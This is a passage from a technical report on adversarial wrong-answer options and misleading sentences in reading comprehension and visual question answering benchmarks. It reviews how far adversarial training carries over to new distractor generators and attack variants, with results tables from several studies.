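On the selected questions, the text-based steps together add 1.62 points, and the images then add another 1.66. Without new text, the images add 2.19 points, so the gains from the two kinds of data partly overlap.

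The paper's main results make the images look more useful than this because they compare images with a contrastive loss to text without one. On the validation questions, the gain is 1.37 points with the images and 0.72 with the text. Adding a contrastive loss to the text raises its gain to 1.34.

There is one hint that the model learned patterns specific to the synthetic text. Training VL-BERT with new answers and distractors, but without the contrastive loss, raises its accuracy by 0.85 points on the selected questions and by 1.72 points on the variants, most of which contain text from the same procedure. The difference between these gains is 0.87 points, far less than the 26 to 28 points by which mixed training raised accuracy on Gobbet's distractors.

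Edited images can contain clues of their own. When Wang and colleagues covered objects with blank boxes, VL-BERT scored 73.67% on the selected questions, compared with 75.03% when they painted over the objects. A box shows that the image has been edited, so a model can learn to look for boxes instead of checking whether evidence is missing. Painting over the objects avoids most of this problem but takes about 2.2 seconds per image.

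The full training also made VL-BERT more likely to give the most attention to an object that the question refers to. It did so in 58.9% of cases, up from 46.8%. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the change is consistent with some of the gain coming from better use of the image.

### Copied and written distractors

The best direct evidence on whether robustness carries over comes from reading comprehension. Si and colleagues used RACE, a dataset of reading exams in which a model reads a passage and picks one of four answers to a question. The task has no images and the models are years out of date, but the attack is the one this report covers, in which only the wrong options change.

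Si and colleagues built two programs that produce distractors without querying the model under attack. One copies phrases from the passage. To train it, they inserted the correct answer into each passage and had the program find it. In the attack they leave the answer out, so the program's best guesses are plausible but usually wrong. From its top 20 guesses, it keeps three that share few words with one another or with the correct answer. The other program is a language model trained on human-written distractors, and it writes new ones from the passage and question.

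In one example, a boy called Everett tries to persuade a town councillor to "provide money for a skateboard park". The copied distractors are "build the ramps", "provide" and "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park". The written ones are "help the town councilor", "help design and build the ramps" and "buy the old school".

The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, falls from 83.7% on the original options to 48.8% on copied distractors and 68.9% on written ones. Si and colleagues then retrained it on the full original training set plus attacked versions of a quarter of the training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and chance is 25.

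| Test options | Original training | With copied distractors | With written distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Copied | 48.8 | 89.4 | 60.3 |
| Written | 68.9 | 73.3 | 86.5 |

Training on copied distractors raises accuracy on copied distractors by 40.6 points, while training on written ones raises it by 11.5. Accuracy on written distractors rises by 17.6 points after training on written distractors and by 4.4 after training on copied ones. In both cases, training on distractors from the other source gives about a quarter of the gain from training on the same source.

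Retraining lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 to 3.7 points, whatever the attacker does. Training on written distractors improves overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the questions the model faces have copied distractors. For a model trained on copied distractors and facing written ones, the threshold is about 46%. The defence may therefore not be worth the lost accuracy when the distractors come from an unfamiliar generator.

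Si and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on all four attacks in their benchmark at once. Of the other two attacks, one inserts misleading sentences into the passage and the other swaps letters within words. This model scores 89.9% on copied distractors and 87.8% on written ones, with a clean accuracy of 81.0%. These are good results against known attacks, but the benchmark has no unfamiliar attack left to test the model on.

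### Recognising machine-made options

The retrained models score higher on the attacked questions than on the original ones, as Gobbet's retrained models did. Si and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to recognise the programs' output. As a control, they trained RoBERTa on the options alone, without the passage or the question. The work on Gobbet does not include this control.

| Options | Options only | Passage, question and options |
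|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.8 | 83.7 |
| Copied | 73.8 | 89.4 |
| Written | 83.7 | 86.5 |

With machine-written distractors, the passage and question add less than three points. A model can find the correct answer almost as well without them by picking the option that does not look machine-written. Si and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may lead to overestimates of robustness.

The same clue could explain some of the carry-over. In every version of the test, a person wrote the correct answer, so a model that learns to recognise human phrasing will do better against any program whose distractors sound less natural, even if it understands the passage no better. This skill doesn't help on the original questions, where people wrote all four options, and accuracy there fell. Training an options-only model on copied distractors and testing it on written ones would show how much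 of the quarter is due to phrasing, but Si and colleagues don't report this test.

Invalid distractors also make the results harder to interpret. For each attack, professional annotators found 49 of 50 sampled questions (98%) answerable, which is compatible with a true rate of unanswerable questions of up to about 11%. Some of the published examples are doubtful. In one, the passage describes how social networks help patients with unusual illnesses find others in the same position, and the question asks what such patients can do by using social networking. The official answer is "get emotional comfort", but the distractor that fools the model, "find other people online", is true according to the passage.

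### When the attack changes slightly

Earlier work on reading comprehension shows that the protection can be narrow. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a dataset in which the model answers by marking a phrase in a passage. SQuAD has no answer options to replace, so their attack, AddSent, adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage.

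One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. AddSent adds the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answers "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway". The added sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

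Retraining a model called BiDAF on misleading sentences helped much less once those sentences were changed. On the original attack, its score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost only 0.7 points on the original passages. Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, for example from "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 before retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar names.

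A year later, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both clues. They put the misleading sentence in a random place in each training passage. They also drew each fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the right type, so if the answer was a city, the fake could be any other city in that set. The table gives F1 scores for a stronger model than BiDAF.

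| Training data | Original passages | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Sentence at random place | Start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With varied attack | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Training on the varied data lowers the score on the original passages by about one point and gives almost equal protection in every column. Most of the benefit comes from varying the position. A model trained with random positions but a fixed list of fake answers scored 73.65 in the last column, only 3.4 points lower.

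The position of a sentence in a passage has no exact counterpart among answer options, since an evaluator can shuffle them, but the fixed list of fake answers resembles Gobbet's pool of 1,516 phrases. The equivalent remedy would be to draw training distractors from the whole range of correct answers, or from several generators. This might not be enough, because every test in the table still uses AddSent's rules for building a misleading sentence. The results show that robustness carries over to new versions of one attack, but not whether it carries over to an attack of a different design.

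Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word, which show whether a synonym or an antonym of it appears in the other text. AddSent often replaces a word with its antonym, and ordinary word vectors represent antonyms poorly. Without adversarial training, these inputs barely helped, raising the score under AddSent from 42.45 to 44.60. With adversarial training, the model scored 78.91 under attack and 84.49 on the original passages, losing almost none of its clean score.

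Hard examples may therefore be of limited use to a model that can't represent the difference they are meant to teach. This could be one reason RevisitedVQA lost 9.8 points of clean accuracy in mixed training. It averages the word vectors in a question, so it has few ways to improve other than learning what Gobbet's distractors look like.

Si and colleagues found an even clearer failure when they adapted AddSent to RACE. Their version adds sentences that combine an altered question with a wrong option. After training on such passages, RoBERTa's accuracy under this attack rose from 62.3% to 88.0%. They then tested both models on passages where the added sentence combines the original question with the correct answer, which should make the task trivial. The original model scored 95.8%, but the retrained model scored only 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

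The retrained model had learned to avoid any option that appears in a sentence resembling the question, even when the sentence is true. The model trained on all four attacks did even worse, at 11.3%. A comparable test for visual questions would give the retrained model a correct option in the generator's typical style, such as "Baseball" for a picture of people playing baseball.

Training on mathematical perturbations also gives little robustness to written attacks. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained models on examples altered with gradient-based changes. Its best model had the highest scores in the study on AddSent, but mostly because it was better at ordinary questions, and it was only slightly more robust.

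### Hard wrong captions

Matching images to captions is closer to multiple-choice VQA, because the model has to pick the right text for a picture from several candidates. The main difference is that there is no question. Benchmarks for this task often test whether models understand how words combine, by using wrong captions that differ from the right one in a small but important way.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that the existing benchmarks were so easy to exploit that models without access to the image beat the best vision-language models. Earlier researchers had produced the wrong captions with fixed rules, which can create ungrammatical or nonsensical text. Hsieh and colleagues instead had language models write fluent ones, and filtered them to remove remaining clues.

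They then tested models that other researchers had trained to understand such combinations better, and found that the improvements from these methods had been "hugely overestimated". Some of the improvement may still have been real. The pattern is the same in reading comprehension, where much of an apparent gain disappears once the wrong answers no longer have the flaws that models can learn to spot.

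### Extra images instead of extra options

Huynh and colleagues report a more encouraging result, though it concerns distracting images, not distracting answer options. They obtained their 16-point gain with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a current vision-language model. The model receives several images, only one of which is relevant to the question, and the answer options stay the same.

The method penalises the model for changing its mind. If $p_0$ is the model's probability distribution over the options when it sees only the relevant image, and $p_N$ is the distribution when it also sees $N$ irrelevant ones, the loss is

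$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{\lambda}{4} \sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Training holds $p_0$ fixed in this term, so the model can't reduce the penalty by worsening its answers on single images.

Huynh and colleagues included a control trained on the same data without the penalty. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, in percent. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every rotation of the options.

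| Model | Relevant image only | Five irrelevant images added | Average for 1, 2, 3 and 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.7 | 51.4 | 59.3 |
| Same data, no penalty | 72.0 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| With penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 74.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

With five added images, ordinary training on the new data accounts for 12.7 of the 15.6 points, and the penalty for only 2.9. The penalty's contribution also depends on its strength, $\lambda$. In the last column, the four values that Huynh and colleagues tried give between 67.1% and 69.6%, so the penalty adds 0.5 to 3.0 points.

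The gains vary widely between benchmarks. On CLEVR, which here asks about the sizes of computer-generated objects, accuracy with added images rises from 49.9% to 82.1%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain is 4.8 points, of which the data contributes 2.1 and the penalty 2.7. On one of them, a counting test called MIMIC, training without the penalty lowers accuracy from 64.1% to 56.4%, and adding the penalty raises it to 65.8%. The penalty therefore matters more than the overall averages suggest, mostly because it prevents training from lowering accuracy.

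The training questions came from a separate collection, so these gains did carry over to other datasets. This transfer is better than any in the results on distractor options. One likely reason is that a model can ignore an irrelevant image whatever it shows, whereas it has to compare a wrong option with the correct answer. Huynh and colleagues also chose their irrelevant images at random rather than searching for the most damaging ones.

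Their penalty would need changes before it could work on distractors, because it compares two distributions over the same options and an attack replaces most of those options. One could add new distractors to the old ones, then compare only the relative probabilities of the options that both versions of the question share.

### GroundAttack's distractors as training data

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether training on GroundAttack's options makes models more robust, which they list as a limitation. The experiment would be cheap. They spent $8.75 on candidate distractors, and if that covered the 6,496 test questions in NExT-QA and MMStar, candidates for the 34,132 training questions in NExT-QA would cost about $46 at the same rate.

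MMStar would make a good test set because its questions already have three sets of distractors, the originals, GroundAttack's and AutoConverter's. A researcher could train one copy of a vision-language model on NExT-QA with its original distractors and another on the same questions with GroundAttack's, then compare the two models on all three sets of MMStar distractors. Every test should have the same number of options as the training data.

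Testing the trained model on AutoConverter's options would show whether its robustness carries over, and testing it on the original MMStar options would show whether it had merely learned to avoid the option that best matches the image. In the original questions, that option is often the correct answer, so a model that avoids it would score lower than it did before training.
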